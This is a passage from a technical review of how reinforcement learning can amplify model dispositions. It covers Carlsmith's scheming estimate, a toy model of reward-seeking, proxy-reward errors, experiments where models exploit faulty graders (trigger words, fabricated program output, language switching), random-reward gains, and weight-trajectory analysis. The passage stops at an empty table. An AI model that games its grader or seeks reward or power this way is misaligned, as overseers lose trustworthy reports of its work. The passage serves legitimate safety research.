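If copies of a model work on parts of one project and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others scores lower. Geodesic suggests that because a scheming motive would sometimes lead a model to defect, it would produce good behaviour slightly less reliably than a sincere motive, so training might shift influence toward the sincere one. *The behavioral selection model* adds that a schemer that only has to earn reward in training may gradually become a reward-seeker, because its other tendencies go unused.

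Overall, Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% that a model developers trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks would be scoring well in substantial part to gain power. He assumes the model is somewhat more capable than people, has coherent goals and understands its situation. He calls the estimate subjective and thinks shorter tasks might lower it.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

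*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical model of how reward-seeking could arise without any long-term goal. The post loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across a set of environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. A model can also score well without such reasoning, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for each environment.

The toy model sorts all attempts in an environment into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. If p is the share that do, the expected reward is

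p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

Each skill is the average reward of attempts of that kind. The skill gap is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill. If reward-seeking attempts average 0.6 and local attempts average 0.4, the gap is 0.2, and p grows.

Both skills improve with practice, up to the same maximum. Each improves in proportion to the share of attempts that use it, multiplied by a constant called its learnability. When reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, so the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts with a higher skill and the local skill improves slowly. It can also become dominant without that initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough to get ahead.

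With several environments, transfer affects the race. The habit of reward-seeking, the skill at it and the local skill each have their own strength of transfer, and the model simply adds up the contributions. If N identical environments train in parallel and a fraction c of each update carries over to every other environment, learning speeds up by a factor of

1 + c(N − 1)

The post's main example assumes that reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly at all. With c at 0.5 for reward-seeking, 100 environments make it spread about 50 times faster. The local skill in each environment improves no faster, so reward-seeking outpaces it. More environments increase the net movement when they all push the same way and the updates transfer, but reduce it when the pushes vary at random.

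In the post, critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. When the author plotted the two against each other on log-log axes, the boundary was nearly a straight line.

A simplified calculation gives a similar line. It holds the reward-seeking skill fixed and assumes that the push on the score is proportional to p(1 − p), as in Reflection AI's equation. While p is small, 1/p then falls at a speed proportional to the skill gap. If each environment lowers 1/p by 2 before the local skill catches up, one environment raises a share of 1% only to 1.02%, because 1/p falls from 100 to 98. With full transfer, about 50 environments would be enough for reward-seeking to take over. For a share of 0.1%, 1/p starts at 1,000, so about 500 environments are needed. A starting share ten times smaller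 needs ten times as many environments, which is a straight line on such a plot.

The result depends on the equation. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a rare behaviour's score moves as fast as a common one's, and the same tenfold difference would require only about 1.5 times as many environments. The number of updates also matters. The toy model trains until it stops changing, so adding environments adds training. With a fixed budget, the number of updates would limit how much reward-seeking could grow, however varied the environments.

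The author also simulated environments that differ from one another, up to 10,000 at a time. Each had a position in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments depended on the distance between them. Starting shares, skills and learnabilities varied at random. The critical diversity again rose as the starting share fell, with similar slopes for three arrangements of the environments. Only the slopes are meaningful, not the absolute numbers, because the author adjusted the distances to bring the results into a convenient range.

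*Physics of RL* assumes that attempts fall into two classes, that a single number describes reward-seeking in each environment, and that practice at the task itself doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. It acknowledges that these assumptions are strong and unrealistic. Relaxing the last assumption would probably favour reward-seeking, since a model that reasons about the grader could also use what it has learned about the task. The post reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in real training, but the equations are untested. To test them, it proposes teaching language models to reward-seek at known rates, training them on one environment and then on several, and measuring the skill gap and transfer directly. If the equations are right, reward-seeking should need a smaller head start when there are more environments.

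One reader of the post objected that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. If a single reward-seeking skill could replace hundreds of local ones, it would be so much easier to learn that training should arrive at it however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill in each environment, it is one more thing to learn and replaces nothing, so training should simply improve the local skill. Which is closer to the truth probably depends on the grader. Knowing that a test suite checks three particular cases can make it unnecessary to understand the program, but knowing that a mathematics grader rewards the correct answer doesn't help to find it.

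The same reader pointed out that reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful across environments, since arithmetic generalises well too. Someone agreed in reply, and guessed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for do too. The toy model would therefore also predict that diverse training favours general competence. It would predict reward-seeking in particular only if there were a lasting skill gap, meaning environments where thinking about the grader earns more reward than thinking about the task. Another reader doubted that reward-seeking would even be easier to learn, since a motive specific to one context may make the most effective strategies easier to think of.

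### Whether a path exists

These arguments all claim that training will tend to produce a disposition because it would earn more reward. A sceptic compared this reasoning to that of a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads to wolves with rifles.

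In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a mutation is an attempt that the model might make. The sceptic imagined a glitch in the video game StarCraft that gives a million points for a particular sequence of 300 actions. A model that chose each correct action half the time would complete the sequence about once in 10^90 attempts, so the points would never affect its training. The sceptic also argued that the rewards in training fit too many descriptions of what a model seeks. If a model earned human approval throughout training, its rewards fit equally well with seeking approval indefinitely and with seeking approval until next year and something else afterwards.

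Another participant replied that trained systems tend to generalize in ordinary ways. For example, programs trained to score well in a video game usually still do so from new starting positions. The sceptic granted that understanding the mechanism is unnecessary when there is evidence that a trait already varies among the things under selection, because something must be producing the variation and selection can act on it.

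The presence condition requires this evidence, and a developer can look for it by sampling a model's attempts before training. Flattery and persistence easily meet the condition, as does reward-seeking in models that sometimes write about the grader in their reasoning. Mild forms of concealment also meet it, but whether each step toward the serious forms also increases the reward is an open question. Scheming is the hardest case because it needs a long-term goal, an understanding of training and a plan that connects them. Carlsmith himself points out that to turn another kind of model into a schemer, training would have to find a series of small changes, each of which improved the reward.

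### How a slight constant error moves the best outcome

A path can also exist without any elaborate disposition, when the reward contains a small, constant error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an environment with three states. An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the means, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the end, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

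Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy is to reach the means and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designers train the agent with a proxy reward that is correct except at the means, where it gives M/20, or 5, instead of −1. They might do this because reaching the means is a sign of progress.

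| Average stay at the means | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 steps | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 100 steps | 2.99 | 0 |
| Forever | 5 | −1 |

Lengthening the stay always raises the proxy reward, so small updates can lead all the way from the best policy to the worst. The loss is hard to notice at first, since doubling the stay reduces the true reward by only 2%.

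If the proxy reward at the means is below about 0.99, the best policy is still to move on at once, and the error does no harm. Just above that value, the best policy is to stay at the means forever. An error of about 2 points is therefore enough to change which policy optimisation ends at, even though the reward for success is 100.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this environment. They define the value of a state as the future reward it leads to, relative to the average. If the proxy replaces any fixed fraction, however small, of the true reward with value, the policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step for a large enough M and a small enough ε.

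They also show how such a proxy can arise. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that choices reflect immediate reward, so it treats vegetables as something Alice enjoys in either case. If people compare single steps by where they lead, the method learns value instead of reward, even with unlimited data.

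The proof covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to stay in but unrewarding in themselves. The failure also requires a constant error. If the grader's mistakes at the means varied from visit to visit and averaged zero, staying there would still earn −1 per step on average, and the best policy would not change.

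## Experiments with noisy and random rewards

Researchers can test how the effects of constant and varying errors differ in language models. They corrupt the rewards in a known way on a task with a reliable grader, such as a program that checks sums, and see what the model learns. When the errors are independent of what the model wrote, the results mostly match what we would expect from averaging. But some models have improved a great deal when trained on purely random rewards.

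### The index J and the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a grader that gives each answer 1 or 0 and sometimes gets it wrong. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes. The difference is Youden's index:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

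A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flips a coin has a J of 0. If a grader passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, J is negative.

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong. On average, a correct answer scores J more than a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer is higher by J/σ. At each step, the log-odds of a wrong answer fall by the step size η times p(1 − p) times this gap. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, so that factor appears twice:

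change in p per step = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Only J can change sign, so its sign determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and the model learns. If J is zero, the share of wrong answers has no average tendency to rise or fall, and it follows a random walk caused by chance in sampling. Rad and colleagues call this "drift", in the geneticists' sense. If J is negative, wrong answers become more common and eventually dominate.

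Suppose a grader passes 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so J is 0.2. If half the model's answers are wrong, the overall pass rate is 60%, σ is 0.49, and the advantage gap is 0.2 / 0.49, or 0.41. With a perfect grader the gap would be 2. The noisy grader therefore moves the model in the right direction at about a fifth of the speed, which makes the crossover time about 24 times as long.

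The delay grows as the model improves. By the equation, training with a noisy grader takes about six times as many steps as with a perfect one to reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 13 times as many to reduce it to 1%. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which enlarges the remaining advantages. A noisy grader keeps marking some correct answers wrong, so σ stays large.

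Rad and colleagues conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate", as long as J is positive. They also show that with a KL penalty, noise lowers the end point too, because it weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty.

### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to write Python programs. Unit tests checked each program, and the researchers randomly changed the results at chosen rates. They used GRPO with groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. Each run lasted 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, and they repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

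| Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The evidence that noise leaves the end point unchanged is weaker, because the runs stopped after two passes through the problems. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the noisy runs would have ended.

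Accuracy at J = −0.1 also collapses much faster than the equation predicts. With J so close to zero, the decline should be slow, and even slower as accuracy approaches zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers. The software gave zero to any answer over the length limit, which would add non-random errors.

At a J of 0.3, passing wrong programs did more harm than failing correct ones, but the difference was only 1.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that most programs were wrong at the start, so a grader that passed 70% of the wrong ones made the scores vary more, which shrinks the advantages.

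Other groups have found a similar tolerance for random errors, though not in every model. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of faulty graders. They report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2). With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. With rewards reversed on half the questions, it learned nothing, as the equation predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed (J = 0.4), where the equation predicts slower learning.

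In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so some of the loss may come from the training set-up.

### Why errors that favour one feature do not cancel

Independent errors weaken every lesson by the same factor. If the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, the average score of any kind of answer is

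false-positive rate + J × (share of those answers that are correct)

The false-positive rate is the same for every kind of answer, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. The difference in expected reward between answers with and without some feature, such as a compliment, is then J times their difference in accuracy. If compliments don't affect accuracy, they don't raise the expected reward under either a perfect or a noisy grader. Random errors can slow training, but they can't push the model toward flattery.

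Suppose that 60% of answers are correct, that 5% contain a compliment, and that the grader passes every answer with a compliment. The grader is wrong about only 2% of all answers, but a compliment raises an answer's chance of passing from 60% to 100%, which adds an average of 0.4 points. This push would overtake sampling luck after about 30 attempts, according to the earlier formula for counting attempts.

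J measures how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones. A grader that passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones has a J of 0.95, whether the wrong answers it passes are those with compliments or are picked at random. Compliments earn extra reward only in the first case, so J can't be used to tell whether a grader's errors favour one feature.

### Random and systematic errors compared

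*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. The researchers trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy. They trained each model for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 256 attempts, four per sum, and no sum appeared twice.

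The grader made random errors in some runs and systematic errors in others, such as passing any answer that contained a particular word. The table gives the percentage of new sums that the models solved on the first attempt.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
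| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The overall error rates differ between rows, but the difference does not explain the result. A grader that randomly passed half of all wrong answers did little damage, while one that began with very few false positives destroyed the model's ability to add. The pattern held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 behaved similarly.

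The two trigger words had different effects because rewarding a word also strengthened the kind of answer it usually appeared in. Models that learned to say "Certainly" mostly put it in front of a correct calculation. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every answer earned the reward, so the advantages shrank toward zero and learning stalled. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something like a Python program and then made up its output.

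To find out what makes a trigger dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be correct. Frequent phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau.

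For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same negative correlation with accuracy. A model rewarded for "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the sum and ended with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" appeared in only 5.9% of answers before training, and the model rewarded for it reached 89% accuracy. A likely explanation is a race, like the one in *Physics of RL*, between learning to solve sums and learning to use the phrase. As the model gets better at sums, more of its answers earn the reward without the phrase, so using the phrase gives less advantage, and a rare phrase may not spread before that advantage disappears.

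The strength of the bias also matters. When the trigger "python" earned a pass only half the time, the models learned almost normally and did not rely on it. A wrong answer with the trigger then scored 0.5 on average, so trying to solve the sum scored better once the model could get more than half of them right. At 80%, the trigger delayed learning for a long time but caused no lasting collapse.

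Egashira and colleagues nearly separated the effect of the direction of grading errors from the effect of their frequency. They compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer, and so favored neither high nor low guesses, with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors because its range was half as wide, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that one-sided errors systematically push the model toward overestimates or underestimates.

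Marking correct answers wrong can also change a model's habits. When the grader failed every correct answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the sums. Judged by accuracy alone, this would look like a delay, but each model had also picked up a lasting new habit.

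Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct grader for some of the steps. With it on one step in every 10, learning was only delayed instead of plateauing, and using it every other step prevented collapse. But in most cases the trigger habit remained, because the models learned to combine it with correct reasoning. This matters for the compounding claim because the correct grader, like the environments where flattery has no effect on reward, diluted the push toward the habit without opposing it. Adding environments with good graders may therefore protect a model's skills without removing a habit that one faulty grader rewards.

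These errors were planted in a single arithmetic task, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar outcomes with flaws that the researchers had not planted. Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with a promising opening, and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With Li and colleagues' judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty answers. Because only some runs collapsed, this result again suggests that early luck affects whether a model finds an error it can exploit.

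Another group planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A reward used outside the laboratory, which favoured creature words and is discussed later, had the same structure as these biases.

The effects of a systematic error do not always spread to other problems. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which weak test suites for programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. Errors in an answer key fall between the two extremes, because the key rewards the same mistake each time a question returns but different mistakes on different questions. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies keys that contain wrong answers generated by a model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average score on five mathematics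 benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They take the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so the two papers' agreement on how to classify the results isn't independent. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, so most of the evidence also comes from one model family.

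### Gains from purely random rewards

If a coin flip decides every reward, J is zero, and Chen and colleagues proved that the average first-order update is then zero too. Training should therefore produce a random walk, with accuracy as likely to fall as to rise. In the Python test with a J of zero, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewards for wrong answers also produced gains. The same methods often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

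Training with random rewards also made the Qwen model reason in code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. After training, the share was over 90%, a rise of at least 1.6 in the disposition score, even though the rewards did not favour writing code. Answers with code were more often correct in this model, so the shift could raise accuracy.

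Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping. In a typical set-up, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability further once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can't reach it, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. The 90% token can still reach the lower limit, which is a 20% fall to 72%. Random rewards push this token up and down equally often, but clipping restricts only the downward pushes, so its probability tends to rise.

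Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* connects this with a problem that DAPO's developers had noticed earlier. Their models' attempts at the same question were becoming nearly identical, which left little new behaviour to reward. They raised the upper limit in response, so that the probabilities of rare tokens could increase more.

### Objections to the result

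In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found no consistent gains from training models on random rewards. With these rewards, GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization could raise or lower accuracy considerably. With RLOO and REBEL, which lack some of the heuristics that GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization use, accuracy stayed flat on random rewards and rose only with correct ones. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, whereas REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which many others descend, did not.

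The results from Oertell's group are hard to compare with those of Shao and colleagues because the set-ups differ. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's group used different training problems, limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and used half of Shao's batch size and a fifth of the learning rate. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, so any effect of the algorithm would take longer to appear.

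Another objection is that the models' starting scores may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. If a test underestimates a model at the start, training can seem to improve its mathematics when it has only improved how the model presents answers. Chen and colleagues note that Shao's prompt left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to such changes. An underestimated starting score could inflate the gains from both random and correct rewards, which might help explain why those gains were so similar.

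Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Wu's team gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards might then help the Qwen model recall answers it had memorised. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

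### Clipping and the loss of entropy

Chen and colleagues dispute that either clipping or contamination explains the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with almost the same settings as Shao and colleagues, including groups of 16 attempts and no KL penalty, but restored the instruction to box the answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved when they turned clipping off, and sometimes fell when they left it on. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at most one-seventeenth as much to the training objective as the unclipped part did.

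The size comparison alone doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of the improvement. With random rewards, the unclipped part of the update averages roughly zero, so a much smaller effect from clipping could eventually exceed it if that effect always pointed in the same direction. At a ratio of 17, this would take about 17², or roughly 290, attempts. The runs without clipping are better evidence, since the model still improved.

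Clipping consistently affected entropy, which measures the spread of a model's outputs. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy did not reliably rise or fall with entropy. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping makes the model more predictable but gives it no information about which answers are correct.

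Entropy can change steadily even when the updates to the disposition score average zero and nothing is clipped. Suppose a model has two options at 50% each, and a random update moves the log-odds up or down by 1. Either way, one option ends at 73% and the other at 27%, so entropy falls. If one option starts at 99%, the same update takes it to 99.6% or 97.3%. The drop to 97.3% adds more entropy than the rise to 99.6% removes, so entropy rises on average. In the formula that Chen and colleagues derive for two options, entropy falls on average when the more likely option is below 82.4% and rises when it is above. This effect depends on the square of the step size, so a first-order calculation misses it.

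Whether a more predictable model is also more accurate depends on what it was already likely to do. Chen and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned from a stronger reasoning model, also improved when trained with random rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the updates became unstable around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy moved like a random walk.

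These results weaken the contamination account but don't rule it out. The smaller Qwen model may be contaminated too, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models behind R1-Distill-Llama-8B also show contamination on MATH-500, so the improvement in R1-Distill-Llama-8B can't establish that random rewards would help a model that had not been trained on the test problems.

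Gupta and Joshi's own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. They measure damage as the total advantage that correct answers should have received but didn't. In a group of 16, the average damage is 4 if 8 answers are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This helps explain why stronger models have steadier training curves, but not why they improve. By the same formulas, a perfect grader would have given the correct answers a total advantage of 4 or 1.75, so random rewards remove all of it on average and leave no push toward correct answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore list the cause of the gains as an open question.

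### A direction that comes from the algorithm

The dispute is mainly about accuracy, but a model's dispositions can shift whether or not its accuracy improves. Oertell's choice problem and Chen and colleagues' entropy measurements both show a training algorithm moving a model in a consistent direction even when the reward favours no direction. In Oertell's test, GRPO favoured choices that were already likely. In Chen and colleagues' runs, clipping determined whether the model's outputs became more or less varied.

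A push from the training algorithm could meet the conditions for consistent drift more easily than a flaw in one grader, because a training run usually applies the same algorithm to every environment, while graders differ. If the algorithm favours common behaviour, the push would be strongest for a model's existing defaults, such as a style of reasoning or a habit of agreeing with the user. It would tend to work against initially rare dispositions, so it offers little support for the worry that training will amplify a rare bad motive.

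The size of the push depends on the algorithm, and developers can measure it. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a random-reward run as a baseline when they report gains in accuracy. The same baseline would be useful for studying dispositions. If flattery rose as much with random rewards as with the real grader, the grader's preferences probably wouldn't be the cause.

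## Measurements of how weights move during training

Consistent drift and a random walk should look different in a model's weights as well as in its behaviour. A researcher who saves the weights during training can measure their distance from their starting values by squaring the change in every weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. This distance should grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps if the updates drift consistently, and in proportion to the square root of that number if they follow a random walk.

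### Distances under evolution strategies and GRPO

Hoy and colleagues made this measurement for GRPO and for evolution strategies, the method whose movement they split into a signal and a diffusion. At each step, evolution strategies make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each. After scoring the copies on the task, the algorithm moves the weights toward the noise of the copies that scored well and away from the noise of the others. The signal shrinks as the model approaches the best weights for the task, while the noise left over from every step keeps adding to the diffusion. If the reward doesn't depend on most directions, diffusion makes up nearly all of the distance after T steps, and

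average squared distance = α² × d × T / N

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. Nothing in this formula needs fitting to the results. With a step size of 0.00075, 4.02 billion weights and 30 copies, the squared distance should grow by 75.4 per step, which gives a distance of about 86.8 after 100 steps.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and yes-or-no questions about a text. Each task took 100 steps with evolution strategies or about 80 with GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. The table's columns for square-root and proportional growth show extrapolations from the distance measured after the first task.

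| After | Evolution strategies | Square-root growth | GRPO | Square-root growth | Proportional growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 87.28 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.76 | 123.4 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 151.2 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| Reading | 173.00 | 174.6 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Under evolution strategies, the weights' movement followed the square-root law to within 1%, even though the model was learning. After 100 steps of training on the puzzles alone, it solved 75.1% of new puzzles, up from 20.5%. GRPO reached 74.5% while moving the weights about 1/87 as far. So the evolution strategies updates did include a consistent movement toward better answers, but a much larger random walk hid it.

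GRPO's distances fall well short of proportional growth and slightly short of square-root growth. This could happen even if its pushes were steady rather than random within each task, because the total distance grows roughly as a square root when each task moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to the others. Perpendicular movements of 1.00, 0.57, 1.18 and 0.81 would reproduce the measured distances exactly. The distances suggest that the four tasks had no large push in common, although a small shared push would barely affect the total.

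A finer test used only the puzzles and ran evolution strategies for 500 steps. A straight line through zero fitted the squared distance with an R² of 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The growth rate was within 4% of the formula's prediction for both Qwen and a Llama model. The main exceptions were small sets of weights that rescale the signals between layers. In the Llama model, most of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as would happen if training on the task pulled them back when they strayed.

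Under GRPO, the whole model's distance from its starting weights levelled off within about 50 of 79 steps, while the learning rate was falling steadily toward zero. With such a schedule, a constant push covers 87% of its final distance by step 50, and a random walk covers 97%. Both curves flatten, so the levelling-off is consistent with either. It also doesn't show that the push had stopped, although the push does weaken once a model has mastered its task, because more of its groups contain only correct answers.

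### One dominant direction in RELEX

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of the movement as well as its length. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, they trained three Qwen models with GRPO on mathematics problems for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. They then used singular value decomposition to split the path of each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the movement each one accounts for. A direction's coefficient at a given step is the matrix's position along that direction.

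One direction dominated the movement of each weight matrix, and the models kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics when the researchers discarded all other movement. The coefficient along this direction grew almost in a straight line, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. The group's method, RELEX, uses this regularity to estimate the weights at step 500 without training past the first 75 or 100 steps. It finds the leading direction from those early steps, fits a line to the coefficient, and extends the line to step 500.

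Consistent drift should look like a steady advance in one direction. But the decomposition computes that direction from the completed path, as the one that fits it best.

### The same analysis of a pure random walk

Singular value decomposition of a random walk yields a dominant direction, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed this effect in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), which Hoy and colleagues cite.

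A random walk's positions after s steps and after a larger number of steps, t, have the first s steps in common. The later steps are independent of these, and independent steps in billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the later steps add almost nothing to the overlap between the two positions. The overlap is therefore proportional to s.

The decomposition depends only on these overlaps. It looks for a pattern over time, c(t), that reproduces itself up to a constant λ:

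sum over s of min(s, t) × c(s) = λ × c(t)

For a long walk the sum becomes an integral, and differentiating twice gives c″ = −c/λ, whose solutions are sine waves. The wave has to be zero at the start, because the walk has not yet moved. It has to be flat at the last step, T, because the slope of c at any step is proportional to the sum of c over the steps that remain. The longest wave that meets both requirements is

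c(t) = sin(πt / 2T)

This is a quarter of a full cycle, rising from beginning to end. Its λ is 4T²/π², and the λ values of all the patterns add up to T²/2, so it accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the squared movement. A straight line fitted to it has an R² of 0.96.

Some researchers subtract the average position of the path before decomposing it. The leading pattern is then half a cosine wave, and the line fits even better.

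| | Measured from the start | Centred on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Leading pattern | sin(πt / 2T) | cos(πt / T) |
| Share of squared movement | 81% | 61% |
| R² of a straight line | 0.958 | 0.986 |

Wei and colleagues measured movement from the start, so a random walk would have given them an R² of about 0.96. Most of their matrices are slightly above that. Adding a constant drift to the random walk raises the calculated R² to 0.98 when the drift over the whole run is about 70% as long as the random movement. The fits therefore suggest some drift, but it could have been smaller than the random movement.

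Another of their measurements gives no sign of drift. In one representative matrix, the first of the five leading directions held 81.4% of the variance among them, compared with the 84.5% a random walk would give. The coefficients for the other four looked noisier and rose and fell during training. The researchers took this as evidence that those directions contain only noise, but the coefficients after the first also rise and fall in a random walk.

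R² can be high even if the movement slows or stops during the run. The quarter wave is flat by the last step, but a straight line still fits it with an R² of 0.96. In the mixture of drift and noise that gives an R² of 0.98, the coefficient is growing at only a quarter of its initial speed by the end of the run.

The models' recovered accuracy is harder to explain by chance, since noise alone wouldn't make a model better at mathematics. It shows that the leading direction contains most of the useful movement, but that direction also contains much of the noise, so the distance moved along it doesn't measure the useful part.

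### Predictions of later checkpoints

Extrapolation is a stricter test than a good fit. Each step of a random walk is independent of the earlier ones, so the direction of the first 75 steps does not predict the direction of later ones. There is then no particular reason to expect further movement in that direction to improve the model.

The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, when RELEX used only the first 75 steps of training.

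| Model | Before training | Predicted for step 100 | Predicted for step 500 | Actual step 500 | Predicted for step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
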